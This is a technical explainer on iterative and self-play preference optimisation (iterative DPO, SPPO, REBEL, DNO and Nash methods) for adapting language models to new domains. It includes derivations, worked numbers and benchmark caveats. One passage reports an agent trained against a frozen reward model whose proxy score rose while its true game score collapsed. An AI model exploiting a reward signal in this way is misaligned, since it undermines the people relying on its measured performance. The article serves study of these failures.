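# Iterative and self-play preference optimisation: adapting language models to new domains without new human labels

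## How a model is retrained on its own preferred answers

Iterative preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model answers each of a set of prompts several times, an existing judge ranks the answers, and a training step makes the higher-ranked answers more probable relative to the lower-ranked ones. The updated model then answers further prompts, and the cycle repeats. The two best-known versions are iterative DPO, which repeats direct preference optimisation, and SPPO (self-play preference optimisation), which trains on estimated win rates. Both are attractive for adapting a model to a new domain, such as medicine or another language, because they need prompts from that domain but don't need people to grade the answers.

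The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model trains on their choices. Early iterative versions still relied on people to compare new answers in each round. Anthropic retrained its models on fresh human comparisons roughly once a week, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024). Few groups can pay for that. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a recipe that replaces the human judges with a model trained on existing preference datasets.

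### Policies, judges and preference pairs

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

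$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Long responses therefore have minute probabilities, and nearly all of the mathematics works with logarithms.

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as the winner, $y_w$, and the other as the loser, $y_l$. The judge is whatever assigns these labels. It may be a reward model, which scores each response separately, or a pairwise preference model, which takes two responses and outputs the probability that one beats the other. It may also be a general language model with a grading prompt or, in self-rewarding models, the policy itself. A generic judge is one built from general preference data and applied unchanged in a domain it was not designed for.

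Judges make many mistakes when two answers are hard to rank. Dong and colleagues trained a reward model and a pairwise model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested both on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The reward model picked the better answer in 99.4% of ordinary chat pairs but only 65.1% of difficult ones, where guessing would score 50%. The pairwise model scored about the same (98.3% and 65.8%). The original Llama model, given only a grading prompt, got 44.3% of the difficult pairs right.

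On-policy data are responses sampled from the current policy, or from the version of it that began the current round. Offline data are a fixed set of responses, usually from other models or from people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that "on-policy", which describes where a response came from, is often confused with "online", which describes whether new data keep arriving. The loop is both, though its samples lag slightly behind the policy because they date from the start of the round and the policy changes with every training step.

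Three other training methods often serve as comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate given responses by raising the probability of every token in them. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples responses, scores them with a reward model and clips each update to limit how far the policy moves in one step. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops PPO's separate value model and instead compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt.

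### From scores to the DPO loss

To turn choices into something trainable, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two scores fixes the chance that one response beats the other:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

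If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. One score per response cannot represent preferences in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Human choices are sometimes circular in this way, and Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason for SPPO in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*.

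The classical next step is to find a policy that earns high reward without straying far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log\,(p(y)/q(y))$ over responses drawn from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $p$ gives more probability to responses that are rare under $q$. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty keeps the policy's responses among the kinds on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single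 high-scoring answer.

PPO can pursue this objective by trial and error, at the cost of holding four models in memory. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

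The best policy takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute, so the formula looks useless. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

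and the troublesome term depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share it. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, it cancels. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, what remains for each response is its implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\Big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Big/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big)$$

The logarithm here, of a response's new probability divided by its reference probability, is the log-ratio. The DPO loss is then the same loss that trains a reward model, with implicit rewards where the scores used to be:

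$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The training loss does not include a separate reward model. The trained policy can also be used to score responses, because anyone with both the policy and the reference model can compute the implicit reward $\hat r$ for any response.

Each training step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$. The weight is close to one when the implicit reward $\hat r$ is much higher for the loser, and shrinks towards zero as the winner's reward rises above the loser's. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weight.

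### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference policy gives the winner a probability of 0.20 and the loser 0.10, leaving 0.70 for everything else it might write. Setting $\beta=1$ keeps the arithmetic clean, though real runs use far smaller values. At the start the policy equals the reference, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. Here are two places where training might take it:

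| | Winner | Loser | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.288 |
| Outcome B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.182 |

In outcome A, the desired one, the winner's log-ratio is $\log 1.5=0.41$ and the loser's is $\log 0.5=-0.69$. The gap of 1.10 gives $\sigma=0.75$ and a loss of 0.288. In outcome B, the winner has lost half of its probability and the loser nine tenths, so the gap widens to 1.61 and the loss is lower. The loss therefore favours B, even though the policy has become less likely to give the answer that the judge preferred and has moved probability to unjudged responses.

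Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in practice and call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Most of that drop was harmless because the probability moved to spelling variants such as "yes". The result was worse when they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

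According to one analysis, lowering the probability of the losing response also lowers the winner's when the network represents the two in nearly the same way, because the same parameters produce both. Filtering out the pairs with the most similar internal representations largely prevented the damage, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that winners' probabilities also fell on test data, so the problem is not confined to the pairs used in training. SPPO's loss gives each response its own target, partly to avoid this problem.

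### The loop, step by step

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes a round of iterative DPO as follows.

1. Collect prompts from the target domain. They need no answers and no labels.
2. Sample $K$ responses to each prompt from the current policy, $\pi_t$.
3. Have the judge score the responses, or compare them with one another.
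4. Take the best response as the winner and the worst as the loser.
5. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
6. Replace $\pi_t$ with the result, $\pi_{t+1}$, and in some versions replace the reference as well. Return to step 2 with prompts that no earlier round has used.

Recipes typically split the prompts equally among the $T$ rounds. Some also keep pairs from earlier rounds. In Dong and colleagues' general scheme, for example, every round adds its data to a growing pool. Sampling takes about 70% of training time, according to an estimate cited in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

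Step 4 matters because of displacement, in which training lowers the probability of the preferred answer. A policy's answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, and *AIPO* (2024) notes that this makes them hard for a reward model to rank. A pair of similar answers therefore risks both a wrong label and displacement. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of $K$ samples makes the two answers less alike, but it also selects the answers that the judge has most overrated or underrated.

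The choice of reference in step 6 changes how far the policy can move from the original model, $\pi_0$. SPPO measures each round's log-ratios against the policy that began the round, and so do the iterative DPO runs in *REBEL* (2024) and *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). In the exact solution above, suppose the judge's reward $r$ never changes and every round reaches its optimum. With a fixed reference, each round aims at the same policy, proportional to $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$. With a moving reference, the exponential factors multiply, so after $T$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(Tr/\beta)$, the same as after a single round with $\beta$ divided by $T$. Real training never reaches the optimum, so the formula gives only a tendency, but three rounds with a moving reference constrain the model to stay near $\pi_0$ much more loosely than the stated $\beta$ suggests.

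One intermediate design restarts from the original model in each cycle and passes on only the data. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tests this design on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with two artificial personality traits. The design did not amplify either trait from cycle to cycle.

### Cold start and three gaps

A new domain often has plenty of prompts but no human preference labels, a problem called the cold start. The problem is harder when the new domain differs from the old one in its prompts, expected responses or standards of quality. This difference, called domain shift, can create three separate gaps.

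The most obvious gap is the prompt gap, in which users in the new domain ask things that the old training data did not contain. The loop addresses this by training on the new prompts.

The response gap is the difference between the responses in the old training data and those the policy now writes. An offline dataset trains the policy to choose between answers it might never give, and contains little information about the errors it typically makes. The gap can be very large. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic training run in which the average ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the initial one exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. Sampling new responses from the current policy closes this gap, because every pair then consists of answers the policy produces.

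The judge gap is the difference between the responses the judge has to rank and those it was trained on. Fresh sampling does not narrow this gap and may well widen it, because each round changes the policy's answers while the judge stays the same. This concern predates language-model assistants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early case of over-optimisation in which an agent was trained on Atari games against a frozen reward model. The agent's score according to that model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted.

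How much accuracy a judge loses in a new domain depends partly on its type. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared separately trained reward models with the implicit rewards of DPO policies trained on the same pairs. The two were about equally accurate on held-out data from the training source, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. Both lost accuracy on data from other sources, but the separate model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward trailed by 3% on average and 7% at worst. The separate model also did better when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses changed, to those of a different model. So a policy that judges its own answers through its implicit reward starts at some disadvantage in a new domain, where prompts and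 responses are both likely to change.

### The labels inside a label-free loop

These methods need no new human labels from the target domain, but they still use many existing labels. Descriptions of them often miss this distinction and say that they need no human labels.

Most of the human labels are in the judge's training data. Wu and colleagues ran SPPO with PairRM, a pairwise preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters. The model card, LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, lists six training datasets. They include human comparisons of summaries and of assistant dialogues, conversations from Chatbot Arena (a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models), and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 graded. Wu and colleagues stress that they used no responses or preferences from GPT-4 or other stronger models. That is correct for the loop itself, but GPT-4's preferences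 still reach the policy through the judge. Their prompts also came from UltraFeedback, so the judge had already trained on prompts of that kind, which is much easier than a real change of domain.

The starting policy also depends on human labels. Experiments usually begin from an "instruct" model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on curated answers and often preference training. Without that training, the $K$ samples might contain nothing worth choosing. Any benchmark used to measure the result also relies, directly or indirectly, on human judgements.

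### AlpacaEval 2.0 and its length-controlled win rate

Many of the experiments report results on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of how well a model follows instructions. Its 805 instructions were chosen to resemble what people typed into a public chat demonstration. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the evaluator and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means parity with the baseline. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the evaluator's designers checked it against 20,000 human annotations.

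The plain win rate has a serious flaw, which is that long answers win. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to be concise and then to be detailed, and its win rate ran from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the evaluator's verdicts, with one term for the model, one for the difference in length and one for the difficulty of the instruction:

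$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta\mathrm{len}}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\mathrm{len})}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the tested model and the baseline, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the win rate had both answers been equally long. Controlling for length narrowed the baseline model's range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

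Length-controlled win rates can still be gamed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's rate from 23% to 29% just by changing the length it asked for, so gaps of a few points between methods deserve some suspicion. A judge trained partly on GPT-4's grading, as PairRM was, also tends to share the evaluator's preferences, and some of a measured gain may come from that overlap. The test instructions are general, so a good score is little evidence of how a model performs in medicine or law.

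The figures from Lin and colleagues' own run of the loop are typical. Their 2-billion-parameter Gemma model started with a length-controlled win rate of 5.88% against GPT-4, and ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback raised it to 10.09%. Two further rounds on new prompts, with a separate reward model as judge, raised it to 13.56% and then 13.86%. With the DPO policy's implicit reward as judge, the same two rounds gave 11.02% and 11.13%.

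## SPPO: turning win rates into a training target

SPPO keeps the loop of sampling, judging and retraining but trains the policy towards a win rate instead of a reward score. The win rate is the probability that a response beats another response from the same policy. Wu and colleagues made this change to allow for circular preferences, which arise easily when a judge represents many people.

Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three answers to a question. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each group's ranking is consistent, yet two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

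Individuals can be inconsistent too, as the psychologist Amos Tversky found in 1969. It is less clear how much this matters for language models. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that models trained to predict pairwise preferences are more accurate than Bradley-Terry reward models. But Dong and colleagues built one of each type from the same Llama model, and the two were about equally accurate.

### The preference game

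Let $\mathbb{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)$ be the judge's probability that response $y$ beats response $y'$. The win rate of $y$ against a policy $\pi$ is the average of this probability over the policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{P}(y\succ\pi\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbb{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

Averaging again, over prompts and over the responses of a second policy, gives the rate at which one policy beats another. This defines a game in which each of two players chooses a policy and receives its win rate as a payoff. The two payoffs always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. SPPO aims for the policy with the best win rate against its most dangerous opponent:

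$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$$

If both players choose $\pi^*$, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by switching alone. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) derives the existence of this equilibrium from von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Since the game treats both players alike, no opponent beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time.

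In the circular example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose two thirds of its comparisons to one that always gave C. If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium policy gives that answer every time.

The judge's preferences set the payoffs, so the equilibrium policy under a generic judge is best only by that judge's standards. The game also has no KL penalty, so its solution can be far from the original model, and only small steps or few rounds keep the policy close.

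### Deriving the loss

Wu and colleagues start from multiplicative weights, a rule for learning to play games that Freund and Schapire analysed in 1999. Each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\mathbb{P}(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big)}{Z_{\pi_t}(x)}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size and the normaliser $Z_{\pi_t}(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula is the exact solution from which DPO is derived, with the win rate as the reward, $\pi_t$ as the reference and $\beta=1/\eta$. But this reward changes from round to round even if the judge does not, because the opponent is the current policy. For example, if a policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, C wins 54% of comparisons against it, A 50% and B 46%, counting a tie as half a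 win. The update then raises the probability of C because C beats A, the policy's most frequent answer.

Taking logarithms gives the log-ratio that each response should have after the round:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}=\eta\,\mathbb{P}(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\log Z_{\pi_t}(x)$$

DPO subtracts one response's equation from another's, so that the normaliser cancels. Wu and colleagues instead fit each response separately, by minimising the squared difference between the two sides:

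$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_t}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\big(\eta\,\mathbb{P}(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\log Z_{\pi_t}(x)\big)\Big)^2$$

This needs a win rate and a normaliser for every prompt. To estimate the win rates, they sample $K$ responses and let the judge compare each with all $K$, counting the comparison with itself as a tie:

$$\hat P(y_i)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{P}(y_i\succ y_k\mid x)$$

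The number of comparisons grows with $K^2$. More samples could provide an estimate of the normaliser, but Wu and colleagues avoid the cost by replacing $\log Z$ with the constant $\eta/2$. That gives the loss they use in practice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\big(\hat P(y)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2$$

A response that wins exactly half of its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same. The probability should rise for better responses and fall for worse ones. The experiments used $K = 5$ and $\eta = 1000$. To match iterative DPO, Wu and colleagues trained on only the best and worst of the five responses and used the other three just to estimate win rates.

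### What the convergence theorem covers

Wu and colleagues prove that the exact version of this procedure approaches the equilibrium. Let $\bar\pi_T$ be the average of the policies from all $T$ rounds. If every round fits the multiplicative-weights update perfectly and $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, then

$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb{P}(\pi\succ\bar\pi_T)-\min_{\pi}\mathbb{P}(\pi\prec\bar\pi_T)=O\big(1/\sqrt{T}\big)$$

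The left side, called the duality gap, is twice the margin by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds 50%, and it is zero at equilibrium.

The theorem applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, but practitioners use the last policy. Running the average would mean storing the model from every round and picking one at random for each prompt. The difference between the average and last policies matters most when preferences are circular. In the example, C gains because A is overused, then B gains because C is overused, and so on. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that under such updates the last policy can keep circling the equilibrium while the average converges to it.

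A perfect fit is also a strong assumption for a neural network trained on a sample of responses, and the constant $\eta/2$ departs from the exact update. The step size is a further problem. The proof in Wu and colleagues' conference version rests on an inequality that holds for any $\eta$ and any opponent $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{P}(\bar\pi_T\succ\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1-e^{-\eta}}{2\eta}-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{\eta T}$$

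For small $\eta$ the first fraction is close to one half, so with enough rounds to shrink the KL term, the average policy must win nearly half of its comparisons against any opponent. At $\eta=1000$ the first fraction is 0.0005, so the guaranteed win rate is at most 0.05%, which is too low to be useful. The theorem is a good reason to try this form of loss, but only experiments can justify using three rounds at $\eta=1000$.

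### Three responses in numbers

Suppose the policy can give only three responses, each with probability 1/3. The judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability 0.8, $y_1$ to $y_3$ with probability 0.6, and $y_2$ to $y_3$ with probability 0.7. A response compared with itself counts as a tie, with probability 0.5, so the win rate of $y_1$ against the policy is $(0.5+0.8+0.6)/3=0.633$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
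|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.633 | 0.467 | 0.400 |
| New probability, $\eta=1$ | 0.379 | 0.321 | 0.300 |
| Exact log-ratio, $\eta=1$ | 0.128 | −0.038 | −0.105 |
| SPPO target, $\eta=1$ | 0.133 | −0.033 | −0.100 |
| Exact log-ratio, $\eta=1000$ | 1.1 | −165.6 | −232.2 |
| SPPO target, $\eta=1000$ | 133.3 | −33.3 | −100.0 |

At $\eta=1$ the approximation is excellent. The true log-normaliser is 0.505 and the constant is 0.5, so the targets are off by only 0.005.

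At $\eta=1000$ the true value is about 632 and the constant is 500. The exact update triples the probability of $y_1$ to nearly 1, a log-ratio of $\log 3=1.1$. SPPO's target would multiply the starting probability by about $10^{58}$. No policy can do that, so the loss cannot reach zero.

A policy's average win rate against itself is exactly one half, and because the exponential function curves upwards, $\log Z$ is at least $\eta/2$. The constant equals this minimum, so the targets are too high unless every response has the same win rate.

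Wu and colleagues justify the constant by considering two extreme cases as $K$ grows without limit. If each response has a 1/2 chance of beating any other, $\log Z$ approaches $\eta/2$. If the responses have a strict order, it approaches $\log\big((e^\eta-1)/\eta\big)$, which is $0.54\eta$ at $\eta=1$ but almost $\eta$ at $\eta=1000$. They chose $\eta/2$ because irrational preferences were part of their motivation, and suggest that others could tune the constant.

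Even in the coin-flip case, the limit is inaccurate for small samples. With $K$ responses, the estimated win rates scatter around one half with a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{K})$. Multiplying by $\eta$ and exponentiating magnifies this scatter, which for large $K$ adds roughly $\eta^2/(8K)$ to the log-normaliser $\log Z$. At $\eta=1000$, this excess falls to 1 only when $K$ reaches about 125,000. With five samples, the largest win rate dominates the sum, and $\log Z$ is close to $\eta$ times that win rate. The targets are also noisy, since an error of 0.1 in a win rate moves a target by 100.

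### Why a poor constant can still work

SPPO's link to policy gradients explains why it can work despite such a bad estimate. A policy-gradient algorithm samples responses and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. The baseline reduces noise but doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities must sum to one and an equal push on every response cancels out.

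For a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $1/\eta$, Wu and colleagues write the gradient of the objective $J$ as the gradient of a squared error:

$$\nabla J=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[-\nabla\Big(r(x,y)-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-b(x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

When $r$ is the win rate, $\pi_t$ is the reference and $b=\tfrac12$, the bracket contains the SPPO loss up to a constant factor. The ideal baseline is $\log Z/\eta$, and SPPO uses one half as a cruder substitute. Unlike an ordinary policy gradient, SPPO draws its samples only once, at the start of the round, so Wu and colleagues call it "semi-online".

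The cancellation is exact only while the samples follow the distribution of the policy being trained. It becomes less exact as the policy moves away from $\pi_t$, and training on only the best and worst of five responses can break it from the first step. The constant then affects what the model learns. In the three-response example with $\eta=1000$, the true normaliser would give targets of 1.1 for the best response and −232 for the worst, so nearly all of the training signal would go into suppressing the worst response. The constant changes the targets to 133 and −100, which splits the signal much more evenly between the two.

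Wu and colleagues got their best test results by stopping after the first pass through each round's data, so the huge targets probably matter more as weights on each response than as values the model should reach. They also found that $\eta=100$ gave a similar final win rate with a much smaller KL divergence from the original model, so this lower value is a sensible starting point for adapting a model without changing it more than necessary.

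### SPPO, DPO and IPO on one pair

SPPO's separate targets address a weakness of DPO, whose loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. IPO (identity preference optimisation) has the same weakness. It replaces DPO's logistic function with a squared error that gives the gap a fixed target. Let $a$ be the winner's log-ratio multiplied by $\beta=1/\eta$, and $b$ the loser's. If the judge's verdict is certain, the losses on one pair are:

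$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(a-b),\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{IPO}}=(a-b-1)^2,\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{SPPO}}=\big(a-\tfrac12\big)^2+\big(b+\tfrac12\big)^2$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, while IPO's is lowest when the gap is exactly one. SPPO's loss is lowest when the winner has risen by one half and the loser has fallen by one half, which also gives a gap of one. The table applies all three losses to the earlier example, where the winner starts at 0.20 and the loser at 0.10, again with $\beta=1$, and adds an outcome C.

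| | Winner | Loser | $a$ | $b$ | DPO | IPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Outcome A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0.288 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| Outcome B | 0.10 | 0.010 | −0.69 | −2.30 | 0.182 | 0.371 | 4.673 |
| Outcome C | 0.10 | 0.018 | −0.69 | −1.69 | 0.313 | 0.000 | 2.847 |

DPO's loss is lowest for outcome B and IPO's is lowest for outcome C, although the winner's probability has halved in both. SPPO's loss is lowest for outcome A, and is far higher for B and C than with no training.

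Wu and colleagues concede that with many pairs per prompt, DPO and IPO would also reach the right policy, because the gaps between responses would together determine every probability. The problem arises when each prompt has only one pair, as is usual in these loops. SPPO's loss penalises a drop in the winner's probability but can't rule it out, because the responses share the network's parameters.

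### Other methods for the same game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced an earlier algorithm for the preference game, Nash-MD. It subtracts a penalty from each player's payoff for KL divergence from a reference policy. The policy trains against a blend of itself and the reference, formed by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling. Sampling whole responses from this blend is impractical, so implementations approximate it one token at a time. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a version, Nash-MD-PG, with a parameter that ranges from 0 (pure self-play) to 1 (play against a fixed data-generating policy).

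*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents a confusingly similar algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). SPO rewards each sample according to the proportion of the policy's other samples that it beats. The paper also proves that one policy can find the equilibrium by playing against itself, without training a second one. For single responses, SPO's idealised update is the same multiplicative-weights rule that SPPO uses. However, SPO implements it with standard reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO, and its experiments were on robotics and games, while SPPO needs only a regression loss that is easy to apply to a large language model.

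*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), or DNO, also uses the win rate against the current policy as its reward, but compares two responses at a time. Its loss is the cross-entropy between a predicted preference, which is $\sigma$ of the difference in their implicit rewards, and a target preference, which is $\sigma$ of the difference in their win rates. Win rates differ by at most one, so the target cannot exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. For $y_1$ and $y_3$ in the numerical example, it is 0.56.

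The practical version of DNO is much closer to iterative DPO. It adds a response from a stronger teacher model to the policy's samples, has a language model score them all, keeps pairs with a large difference in score and trains on these with the ordinary DPO loss. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, explain that this version does not inherit the theory's guarantees. Their implementation, with GPT-4o as teacher and scorer, raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% in three rounds. GPT-4o was also the evaluator, which may have inflated the result.

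Their ablations suggest that the teacher matters a lot. Removing its responses, removing the pairs carried over from earlier rounds, and accepting only pairs that the teacher won each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. Varying the number of the policy's own samples from 1 to 7 changed the score by at most 2.1 points. So DNO is a weaker option for a new domain without a good teacher. Tsai and colleagues also tried SPPO, and it scored below the original model, but they had tuned only the learning rate and drew no conclusion from the result.

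*REBEL* offers the most direct alternative to the constant $\eta/2$. It fits the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their rewards:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2$$

In REBEL the normaliser cancels exactly, and with win rates as rewards the method becomes SPPO without the approximation. *REBEL* criticises SPPO's constant as a heuristic, and the numbers above support this criticism. However, REBEL sets a target only for the gap between the two responses, so its loss, like IPO's, can reach zero while the winner's probability falls. SPPO uses a wrong constant but gives each response a separate target.

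REBEL's theory also rests on weaker assumptions. For ordinary rewards, its best policy after $T$ rounds falls short of any comparison policy by at most $O\big(\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\epsilon}\big)$. Here $\epsilon$ is the average squared error of the fit on the sampled data, which need not be zero. $C$ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under one of the sampling distributions. It becomes very large when the comparison policy gives answers that are almost never sampled. The bound is therefore of little use in a new domain if the starting model hardly ever gives good answers.

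The size of a preference also seems to be useful information. One round of REBEL on Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 44.9% for DPO on the same responses with the same reward model. DPO used only which response won, while REBEL also used the difference in score. REBEL's second and third rounds reached 50.0% and 49.7%, so most of the gain came in the first round.

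### Making the last policy converge

SPPO, SPO and the theoretical version of DNO guarantee only that the average policy approaches equilibrium. Nash-MD guarantees that the last policy converges, with an error that shrinks as $1/T$, but to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* explains that the penalty gives the game a single equilibrium. A stronger penalty speeds up convergence but moves that equilibrium further from the one the judge's preferences alone would give.

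Wang and colleagues' magnetic preference optimisation combines the advantages of both. Each update balances winning more comparisons against staying close to both the previous policy and a reference policy called the magnet. With a fixed magnet, the distance between the latest policy and the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1/(1+\eta\alpha)$ at each step, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the magnet's pull. The algorithm then moves the magnet to the policy it has reached and starts again. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence of penalised equilibria converges to the equilibrium of the original game. In practice, they cannot tell when a policy has reached equilibrium, so they move the magnet after a fixed number of steps.

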